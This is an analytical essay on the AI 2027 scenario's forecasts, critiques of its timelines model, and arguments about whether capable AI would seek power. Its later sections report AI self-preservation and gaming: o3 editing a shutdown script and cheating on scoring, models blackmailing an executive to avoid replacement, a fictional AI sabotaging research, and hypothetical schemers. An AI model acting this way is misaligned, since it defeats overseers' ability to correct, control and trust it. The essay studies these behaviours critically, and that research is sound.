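The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible at each stage. They then asked what would most likely happen from the same starting point if humans kept control. The slowdown ending is their best guess about a good outcome, and including it doesn't mean they thought the two endings equally likely. They don't recommend either ending as a plan.

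### Why the authors' median dates were later than 2027

Many readers assumed that AI 2027 predicted AGI would probably arrive by 2027. Its first footnote said that the authors' medians were somewhat later, and that 2027 was closer to their mode, the single most likely year. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spread the remaining 47% over later years and never. The mode is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is 25%. The median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%.

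Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started writing and had moved to 2028 by publication. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The team considered moving the story back a year, but decided that rewriting it would take too long and wouldn't change its implications. That was reasonable for a story about what might happen but a poor way to communicate a forecast, because the title has a date in it and few people read footnotes. In November 2025 the authors added a clarification to the introduction of *AI 2027*.

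### The original timelines model

The authors published a separate model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. Its simpler version extends the trend in METR's time horizons:

1. Start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, doubling every 4.5 months.
2. Decide how long the horizon must be for a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years of human work. Another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, chose six weeks.
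3. Choose the shape of the trend. The forecasters gave about 40 to 45% to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They gave slightly more to a steady doubling time and 10% to slowing growth.
4. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough.
5. Shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.
6. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly drawn values, to get a range of dates.

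For step 5, the model gradually increases the speed of algorithmic progress as AI gets closer to a superhuman coder. It averages this speed with the growth of computing power, which AI doesn't accelerate. If algorithms improve four times as fast, for example, overall progress is (4 + 1)/2, or 2.5, times as fast.

The forecasters preferred a version called "benchmarks and gaps", because success on tidy test tasks doesn't make an AI good at real work. The model starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The time horizon then grows until AI can handle projects of up to about a month with clear instructions and automatic tests. The model then adds time for the remaining gaps, such as the greater complexity of real software. With the forecasters' central values, extending the horizon takes about 18 months and the other steps about 24.5, before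 allowing for faster research. More than half of that time comes from direct guesses about abilities that no AI yet had.

Faster research matters a great deal to the result. In the original benchmarks-and-gaps model, leaving it out moved Lifland's median four years later.

### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timelines model and its code. The central objection concerns the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each one takes 10% less time than the one before, then *n* doublings take

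*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 10 × *T*. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings take 60 months in total.

| Doublings | Growth in time horizon | Steady doubling time | Each 5% shorter | Each 10% shorter | Each 15% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About a thousandfold | 60 months | 48 | 39 | 32 |
| 20 | About a millionfold | 120 months | 77 | 53 | 38 |
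| 40 | About a trillionfold | 240 months | 105 | 59 | 40 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 120 | 60 | 40 |

The arrival date therefore barely depends on how capable AI is at the start. Suppose an AI needs ten more doublings to become a superhuman coder. If its starting horizon were a thousand times shorter, it would need twenty. This would delay the superhuman coder by five years at a steady pace, but by only 14 months on the curve with 10% shrinkage. Making the starting horizon a further million times shorter would add only six months. When one reader changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

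The same property reduces the effect of disagreements about the endpoint. Lifland's endpoint of ten years of work is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's six weeks. With the model's first doubling time of 4.5 months, this difference adds about 28 months to the forecast if the doubling time stays constant, but only about eight on the superexponential curve. The date depends mainly on how long the first doubling takes and how much each later one shrinks. In the original model, the forecasters fixed the shrinkage at 10%, with no allowance for uncertainty.

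As titotal accepted, a curve that reaches infinity can still be a good approximation over a short range. Using one requires some reason to expect doublings to get easier. Lifland and Kokotajlo argued that someone who can do a hundred-year project needs few new skills to do a thousand-year one, while going from one-day to ten-day projects requires learning to plan. An AI that equalled humans at everything would also match them on tasks of any length, if it had as much time.

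Titotal replied that people manage very long projects by learning as they go, whereas AI systems usually need retraining. On the model's central values, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, even without any speed-up from AI doing research. It is hard to see what would cause such a jump. The argument about skills makes some acceleration plausible, but it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10% less time, or that the acceleration had already begun in 2025.

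Another argument for acceleration was wrong. The forecasters cited the shrinking delay between training and release as support for the superexponential curve. Suppose a company finishes one model in January and releases it in August, then finishes the next one the following January and releases it that February. The releases are six months apart, even though the models were finished twelve months apart. Shrinking delays make progress look faster than it is, so they are a reason to expect slower growth. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

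### Mismatches between the code and the published account

Titotal found several places where the code differed from the impression that the published account gave:

- The write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would match the best humans. The simulation ignored this curve and used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. A table in the write-up did list those dates, but many readers would have thought that the data produced them.
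- The model that the forecasters called "exponential" still accelerated, because they also applied the speed-up from AI-assisted research to it.
- Projected backwards, that speed-up implied that progress was more than 50% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI was 3 to 30%.
- A widely shared graph of time horizons used doublings that got 15% easier each time, instead of 10%, and left out the two earliest models. It hadn't come from the timelines model at all.

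The graph was the most serious of these problems. Alexander and Kokotajlo had compared new AI models with it and treated the close match as weak evidence for their forecast. When Lifland later ran the actual model and selected the runs that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027, the graphed curve was barely within their range. On a correct graph, the newer AI models would have been slightly above the prediction, so the error didn't make the forecast look better than it should have. But it did give the false impression that a tested model had predicted the data.

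When a forecast mixes different curves, greater uncertainty about the doubling time can also move the median date earlier. Suppose 45% of the simulated runs use the superexponential curve and all finish before the others, and another 45% use a steady doubling time. The median then falls among the fastest ninth of the steady runs, which get faster as the uncertainty grows.

### Rival curves through the same data

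METR's graph had only eleven data points at the time. Titotal drew six curves that someone could defend as a fit to those points, if allowed a plausible excuse for ignoring some of them. They reach the two thresholds for a superhuman coder at very different times:

| Curve | Six weeks of work | Ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The model's superexponential curve with faster research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
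| Steady growth at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

This is the most useful part of the critique, because it shows that the data did not determine the shape of the curve. The two fastest curves have since proved wrong. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland still placed the full automation of coding in the future. But most of the other curves still put a superhuman coder within ten years, so titotal's table is a good argument against confidence in 2027 but gives little reason to think that nothing dramatic will happen soon.

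### What Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding errors. They agreed that the graph was misleading and that they should have explained more clearly which numbers came from judgement. Lifland said he had run out of time to make a proper graph before publication. They also agreed that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out of the model.

The AI 2027 forecasters rejected the objection that their model should include only what the data could support. They argued that leaving out an important factor because nobody has measured it is still a guess, and a worse one. They called their timelines model the best available and challenged critics to produce a better one. Their updated versions still gave a 25 to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Rejecting the superexponential curve completely, while keeping the other assumptions, would still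 give a chance of more than 10%.

The AI 2027 forecasters are right that forecasting AGI requires judgement. But if judgement determines the answer, the simulation adds little evidence, and readers should give the forecast about as much weight as the forecasters' opinions. Even the best available model can be unreliable, just as the best available forecast of the weather a year from now is nearly useless for planning an outdoor event.

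The story also relied on the timelines model less than many critics and supporters believed. Kokotajlo said the team chose 2027 early, based on his own median forecast, and developed the model alongside the story. They used the model mainly to check that 2027 was plausible. One team member estimated that it took about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The story did draw directly on the forecast of computing power. Titotal's critique therefore removes much of the support that readers thought the timelines model gave *AI 2027*, but it doesn't refute the scenario.

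### How the dates moved later and then earlier

Lifland's first revision, in mid-2025, made the model's median forecast about one and a half years later. A new model in December 2025 forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human programmers. This milestone is slightly easier than a superhuman coder, but the dates still moved later.

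| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

Gary Marcus treated the move to later dates as a vindication. He wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now agreed that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry about having been misled. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his date about a year and a half earlier.

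AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the earlier dates. New models had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. The second change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. His impression of the model is legitimate evidence, but it is hard for anyone else to check.

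By August the team had become less satisfied with time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the date. The team prefers the one that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

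Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift in August 2026 was 2, that the uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028. If the uplift in August 2026 was 1.2, the date moves to around May 2029. If the uplift was 2 but the doubling time is 3.5 months, it moves to late 2027.

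The doubling-time estimate is the weakest part of this method. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months. But the 1.25 is a median from a survey of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. Both are also self-assessments, which have been badly wrong before. The forecasters allowed for some of these problems by choosing a longer doubling time, but that choice again makes the result depend on their judgement.

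The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters then had to guess what an AI company's revenue would be when it first had an automated coder.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Agreement between methods is good evidence when their errors are independent, but here the same people chose the uncertain numbers for each method and already had a date in mind. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased, and that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before settling on his own figures for it. The agreement shows that their beliefs about revenue, uplift and time horizons are consistent with each other, but it is much weaker evidence for the dates than three independent estimates would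 be.

After METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, the team brought its dates forward again and predicted an AI better than the best human AI researchers during 2027. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of this is somewhat below 50%. He welcomed the direction of the change but asked why people needed a METR report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been telling them.

Lifland's median forecast for coding moved two years later and then a year and a half earlier within twelve months. Such revisions don't by themselves discredit a forecaster, since anyone who updates properly on surprising evidence will sometimes move a date in both directions. But any single date from this team should come with an allowance of at least a couple of years either way.

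### Grading the predictions

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

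The 65% depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors considered the category averages more informative. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026 and gave a range of 70 to 90% in August. In the meantime they had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, so the increase isn't entirely due to faster progress.

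At 65% of the scenario's speed, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. This assumes that every part of the scenario slows down equally, which may not hold. Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, whereas its 2027 intelligence explosion depends on AI accelerating its own development. A good grade for 2025 and 2026 shows that the trends were extended well, but it is much weaker evidence that the explosion will follow. The authors acknowledged this difference, writing that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they described.

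Some details were accurate. The story's section on early 2026 is titled "Coding Automation", and the leading model in it is bad at video games it hasn't played before. Real models also did very badly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, although they improved rapidly afterwards. The scenario predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind American ones, and the Epoch Capabilities Index suggested a gap of about seven months.

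The largest errors concerned politics and public opinion. In the scenario, China begins nationalising its AI research in mid-2026, pools its companies' work and sends most new chips to one enormous site. As of August, the team had seen no sign of this. Public concern about AI, as measured by the survey they had chosen, also hadn't risen as predicted. They now wonder whether they chose the wrong survey, because AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters can excuse almost any miss by changing the measure afterwards.

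Naam found that AI handles much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than benchmarks suggest, but he still calls many of these forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate". He complains that they had to rely on benchmarks because companies had published little data about real work. If he is right, a grade that relies heavily on benchmarks will overstate how closely events are following the scenario.

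### How detail affects probability

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true. If a scenario has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the earlier ones, the chance that all 20 happen is 12%. But detail also makes a scenario more persuasive. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

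Alexander is a skilled writer, and readers of *AI 2027* who can picture the whistleblower and the emergency meetings may forget how many things would have to happen first. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said that working out a specific case can be valuable even if it is unlikely.

Marcus calls *AI 2027* a work of fiction and says there is only a very small chance that events will go exactly as it describes. He is right, but the same is true of every detailed story about the future, including one in which AI progress stalls in 2027 for specified reasons. A useful criticism has to identify details on which the outcome depends. The story could be wrong about the size of an anti-AI protest in Washington without affecting anything else. A more important detail is that in March 2027, its AI models stop reasoning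 in readable text and start using long lists of numbers. *AI 2027* says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be considerably more hopeful.

The reverse error is to treat the whole catastrophe argument as no more probable than one scenario. Humans could lose control without China stealing an AI model, and in 2031 instead of 2027. *AI 2027* can't show how many other scenarios end in loss of control, so its low probability is compatible with either a safe or a very dangerous future.

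### Politics in the story

The most doubtful parts of *AI 2027* are its guesses about what governments will do. Forecasters can extend a trend in computing power, but they have no similar trend for predicting how a president will respond to a leak to the press. The tabletop exercises helped with these guesses, although participants playing officials don't answer to voters or courts or risk their careers.

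The story's political assumptions also push in the same direction for most of its length. China joins the race, the American government declines to slow OpenBrain down, and the theft leaves DeepCent close enough to make a pause look dangerous. The two endings depend on the choice these assumptions create. The failed China prediction is only one miss, but it concerns the rivalry that makes stopping so difficult. Real governments might still race for other reasons.

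According to Antena 3, Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that people were starting to realise how much real-world inertia would delay complete social change. This is a fair objection to how fast society changes in AI 2027, but a weaker one to the scenario's intelligence explosion, which takes place inside one company.

In August 2026 the forecasters also changed what their dates mean. Their documents had implied that the dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, but in practice some of the forecasters had assumed that nobody would. They now forecast when each milestone would arrive if development went as fast as technically possible. This is clearer, but it doesn't predict what will actually happen. If there is a 60% chance of an automated coder by some date without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would certainly delay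 it past that date, the actual chance is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. News reports that omit the condition will make AI seem more imminent than the forecasters believe.

### Forecasts and illustrations

The detail that makes *AI 2027* unlikely also makes it easier to criticise. The forecasters published their code, which allowed Titotal to show that the superexponential curve was nearly insensitive to its starting point. The authors had given a date for their prediction about China, so they could discover that it was wrong. A forecast that AI will "transform society in the coming years" is too vague to be proved wrong. Critics of *AI 2027* can say where the story first goes wrong, and the authors offered prizes for alternative scenarios.

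A scenario can also be useful without being a forecast. AI 2027 compares its scenario to the American military's exercises about a war over Taiwan. Officers can plan for an invasion next spring without believing it will happen then, because they want to find out whether they have enough ammunition and who would give the orders. An AI company might similarly discover that nobody has the authority to shut down a model that its researchers suspect of sabotage. That discovery would be useful even if such a model arrived ten years later than the scenario predicts or never arrived at all.

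*AI 2027* states that its goal was predictive accuracy, so critics are entitled to judge it by its dates. Defenders who cite it as a successful forecast when events match it can't excuse its misses by calling it a mere illustration. Titotal worried that people were making major life decisions because of the story. Someone who gives up a pension or drops out of university because of it is using it as a forecast, and would need to know its authors' probabilities, including the chance that nothing of the sort happens for decades.

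Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments use global rules to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, the plan would also open data centres and training methods to outside scientists and inspectors, and tax the proceeds of automation to pay people who lose their jobs. Kokotajlo doesn't expect this to happen by default. He puts the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%, and the chance that the current course ends in a catastrophe such as human extinction at about 70%.

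The way to evaluate Plan A is to ask whether inspectors could detect a secret training run, whether countries would gain more by cheating than by complying, and what would happen if one of them left. Research on these questions could show whether the plan would work if adopted, even if no government ever adopts it, so it would be pointless to grade the plan in 2030 by counting how many of its events had occurred.

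## Whether capable systems would seek power

In *AI 2027*, the fictional model Agent-4 secretly sabotages research that might expose it. Premise 3 of the catastrophe argument is that real systems will also have aims that conflict with ours. Its defenders rely on Nick Bostrom's theses of orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and don't usually claim that machines will hate people or enjoy power.

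### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system could understand chemistry, politics and moral philosophy better than any human and still have almost any final goal, such as calculating digits of pi. The thesis is that such a mind is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Bostrom lists acquiring resources, staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and developing technology. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

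Bostrom's best-known example is a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can always use more metal and energy, and people are in its way because they might switch it off. The goal is dangerous because it has no upper limit and leaves out everything else people care about.

Gaining resources or technology would not help with many goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery.

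### Pinker on the wish to dominate

Steven Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He argues that people who fear an AI takeover wrongly attribute the desire to dominate to intelligence, when it comes from evolution. Humans are intelligent and often want to dominate each other because natural selection produced both traits, and it rewarded our ancestors for beating rivals to food, status and mates. Engineers who build an intelligent machine need not give it a desire to dominate.

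Bostrom could agree with almost all of this, because Pinker's separation of goals from intelligence is close to the orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes from this separation that an intelligent machine needn't want power, but Bostrom replies that it may seek power without wanting it for its own sake. A system that persistently works around obstacles to a badly specified aim may treat the person at the off switch as another obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction to come about this way, as a side effect. The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they offer no theory that data could refute.

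This reply refutes the claim that a takeover requires an evolved lust for power. But it applies only if the system is persistent, has an aim that more power would serve, and cares too little about the harm it does. None of these follows from intelligence, so Pinker is right that we can't tell from a machine's intelligence alone whether to fear it.

Pinker's argument is weaker if he thinks that machines will lack such traits because they did not evolve. Language models learn from text written by humans, who did evolve, and that text contains many examples of people scheming for power. Reinforcement learning is also a kind of selection, although it selects for high scores rather than offspring. IThome reports that Pinker does take seriously the dangers of AI agents without adequate constraints, bioterrorism and cyberattacks, and that he recommends careful safety engineering, independent oversight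 and human control.

### Knowing what people want and being moved by it

Another objection is that a superintelligence would be too clever to misunderstand its instructions. Russell imagined a system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test more drugs. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) put this plan to GPT-4o, by then an old model. It refused on the grounds that the point of curing cancer is to save lives and prevent suffering.

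Understanding an instruction is different from caring about it. A fraudster may know what his victims want and use that knowledge to rob them. A system could likewise predict that its designers would strongly object to an action and take it anyway, because training had made it pursue something else. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could identify what people want. The answer is weaker evidence of what the model would do with a laboratory and a strong incentive, because much of its training rewarded saying the right thing.

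A small-scale version of this problem already exists. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks by exploiting the scoring program. The model hadn't misread the request. When METR asked it afterwards whether the user had wanted this, it answered that the user had not.

Thorstad's argument still has some force. Older examples of bad goals come mostly from simple systems that had no concept of what their designers wanted. One was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside, so it learned to flip the block over instead. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when placed in an environment full of keys. A language model can understand a goal stated in ordinary words, including the unstated limits that any reasonable person would assume. If training makes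 the model act on that understanding, its intelligence helps with safety.

He also points out that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or that values some other goal so highly that it outweighs everything else. Cheating on a programming test is a much milder form of misalignment, but it does refute the idea that understanding people's wishes is enough to make a system follow them.

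### Counting possible goals

Some defenders of the catastrophe argument expect AI systems to have bad goals because there are many more bad goals than good ones. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form: if there are many more possible Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed a version about schemers, systems that pretend to share our aims until they can safely pursue their own. A schemer can behave well in training with almost any ulterior goal, while a system that is honestly on our side must have one of a few goals. On this argument, most systems that would pass training are therefore schemers.

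Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network is trained on 900 photographs to tell cats from dogs, then tested on 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label the new photographs. Only one is completely correct, and almost all the rest are about half wrong. Going by the count, we would expect the network to do no better than guessing, yet networks routinely do far better on photographs they haven't seen. Training is far more likely to produce some solutions than others, so we can't infer much from the number of bad ones.

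This convincingly answers the claim that every possible goal is equally likely, but it doesn't show that training favours the right one. With photographs, developers can measure errors on new examples and change their methods until the errors shrink. They have no equally reliable test for hidden goals, because a scheming system would pass such a test. Developers can penalise power-seeking when they notice it, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that this could inadvertently reward discreet or unobserved power-seeking.

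Both sides therefore need to explain which goals training produces. The keys-and-chests experiment shows that training can favour the wrong goal when it earns the same reward as the intended one. It also suggests that developers could address this by training in environments where the two goals lead to different behaviour. It is much less clear whether they can do this for goals such as "be honest" and "seem honest to the graders".

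### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They consider an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and they define its power in state *s* as

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

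*V*(*s*) is the total reward from the best plan starting in *s*, where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because power concerns the future. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. An agent therefore has more power in a state if it could do well from there whatever it turned out to want.

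A simplified example shows how Turner and colleagues' argument applies to shutdown. An agent can switch itself off, or it can stay on and settle in any of four rooms. Five different rewards can be assigned to these five outcomes in 120 ways, and being off gets the highest reward in only 24 of them. In the other 80%, the agent has a reason to stay on. They prove a much more general version of this result, and they conjecture that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

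One of Thorstad's objections replaces the off state with a place he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move among many harmless states there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and there are four rooms outside, the best outcome lies in Dreamland in 10 of 14 cases. By the same reasoning as the shutdown argument, most agents would choose Dreamland, and we could make AI safe by telling it about the place. One could reply that an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same. But then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do, and the shutdown argument relied on that prediction.

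Thorstad also denies that rearranging an agent's rewards reveals much about the agent. He would, for example, rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more arrangements in which he is a criminal. These extra arrangements don't make him any more likely to have been a criminal, because his values come from his upbringing and capacity to learn rather than from random assignment.

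Turner's later work, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a case in which gaining power is a detour. Its numbers match those of a journey in which one road leads to a crossroads with access to three prizes, and another leads more directly to two of them. If each prize has a random value between 0 and 1, the best of three is worth 3/4 on average and the best of two 2/3, so the crossroads offers more power. But a traveller in a hurry goes there only if the best prize is the one the direct road doesn't reach, which happens a third of the time.

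### Having power and pursuing it

The theorems also don't show that an agent would try to get everything it would find useful. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but doesn't try to become one, because the effort would outweigh what he expects to gain. Thorstad could use the money from a bank robbery but doesn't rob banks, because he also values the welfare of others and the rule of law.

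Gallow tested the thesis by assuming that an agent's desires are completely random, which should be a favourable case for it. With only two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if only one of them brings resources. But he did find that the agent leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later.

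The last of these can lead an agent to risk its life, although it sounds like self-preservation. Suppose an agent can stop playing Russian roulette or pull the trigger, and gets the same choice again each time it survives, for up to nine rounds. One of its ten possible plans is to stop at once. The other nine begin with pulling the trigger, which leaves more choices open, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan will probably risk its life.

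The bias towards keeping one's desires is more worrying, because an agent with it might resist correction. In Gallow's simplest case, an agent that keeps its desires can later pick whichever of two outcomes it prefers, while an agent that changes them is sure to get a particular third outcome. If the values of the three outcomes are random and independent, keeping its desires is best two times out of three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require even this bias, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any of its goals. That may be right, but an agent that plans ahead using its present goals could still have a motive to prevent them from changing.

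Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the original thesis. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, and proves that agents with random goals tend to prefer power under several versions of this definition. Survival counts as a form of power, for example, if a surviving agent could always bring about the same outcomes as its death would by doing nothing.

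Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions about survival largely because Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, while Gallow's may also care about how they reach them. An agent that cares about both might dislike taking time away from its work to disempower humanity. For real systems, much may therefore depend on whether developers reward only results or also train models to care about how they act.

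Tarsney accepts that we can't always say which of two options gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 50% and leaves the others at about 17% each. The first is better for an agent that dislikes only one outcome, because it can be sure of avoiding it, while the second is better for an agent that likes only one outcome, because it has a 50% chance of getting it instead of 33%.

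This difficulty disappears if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, because being able to bring about anything is useful for every goal. Even then, whether the agent should attempt a takeover depends on what it could get by cooperating. Suppose a successful takeover gives it everything it wants and a failed one leaves it with nothing. If it could get 60% of what it wants by cooperating, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it could get only 5% by cooperating, a 6% chance is enough. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little help in understanding AI agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful agents can't hope for anything close to absolute power.

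Thorstad and Gallow have shown that a takeover doesn't follow from an agent's rationality alone, but not that trained systems will be safe. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what desires AI systems are likely to have.

### Whether a machine has to be conscious to want something

The Hinternet, an online magazine, argues that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case makes sense only if machines become conscious. On this view, only a being with real intentions can have malign ones, so whether an AI truly wants anything affects what we should predict it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, "wants" to win depends on how you define the word.

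Their answer is good enough for chess. Anyone who plays Stockfish can predict that it will defend its king and exploit mistakes without knowing whether it feels anything. Similarly, a system that persistently steered towards an outcome in the physical world could be dangerous whether or not it felt anything.

But Stockfish also shows that a system can pursue a goal without protecting its ability to achieve it. It has never tried to stop anyone from switching off its computer, even though being switched off would keep it from winning, because it considers only moves on the board. An AI agent with a command line can take many more kinds of action, including some that affect the computer it runs on. Researchers can test whether it uses those actions to protect its task, and the answer doesn't depend on whether it is conscious.

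### Experiments on shutdown and deception

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit group, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that a script would soon shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 sometimes altered the script to keep working. It did so in a small share of runs even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

The same year, Anthropic put models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. The messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the plan.

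Critics say that such experiments encourage the behaviour they find. Palisade's models were told both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When researchers at Google DeepMind made clear that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the model they tested. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models, which reduced the resistance but didn't always eliminate it. The resistance looks more like persistence in a task than fear of death. That supports Pinker's claim that machines lack our drives, but Bostrom's argument also requires only this kind of persistence.

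The blackmail experiment is more contrived. The emails gave the model a motive and material for blackmail, and left it few other ways to keep its position. A thriller would set up its plot in much the same way, so the model may just have continued the story. However, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test. But what a model writes about its beliefs doesn't reliably show what causes its behaviour. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute compared this line of work to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which relied too heavily on striking anecdotes and made too little use of control conditions.

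A contrived test can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but not how often it will. Suppose a situation like the one in Anthropic's test arises in one conversation out of ten million, and the model misbehaves in 80% of such cases. With 300 million conversations a day, there would be 24 incidents daily, but there would be none if the situation never arises outside a laboratory.

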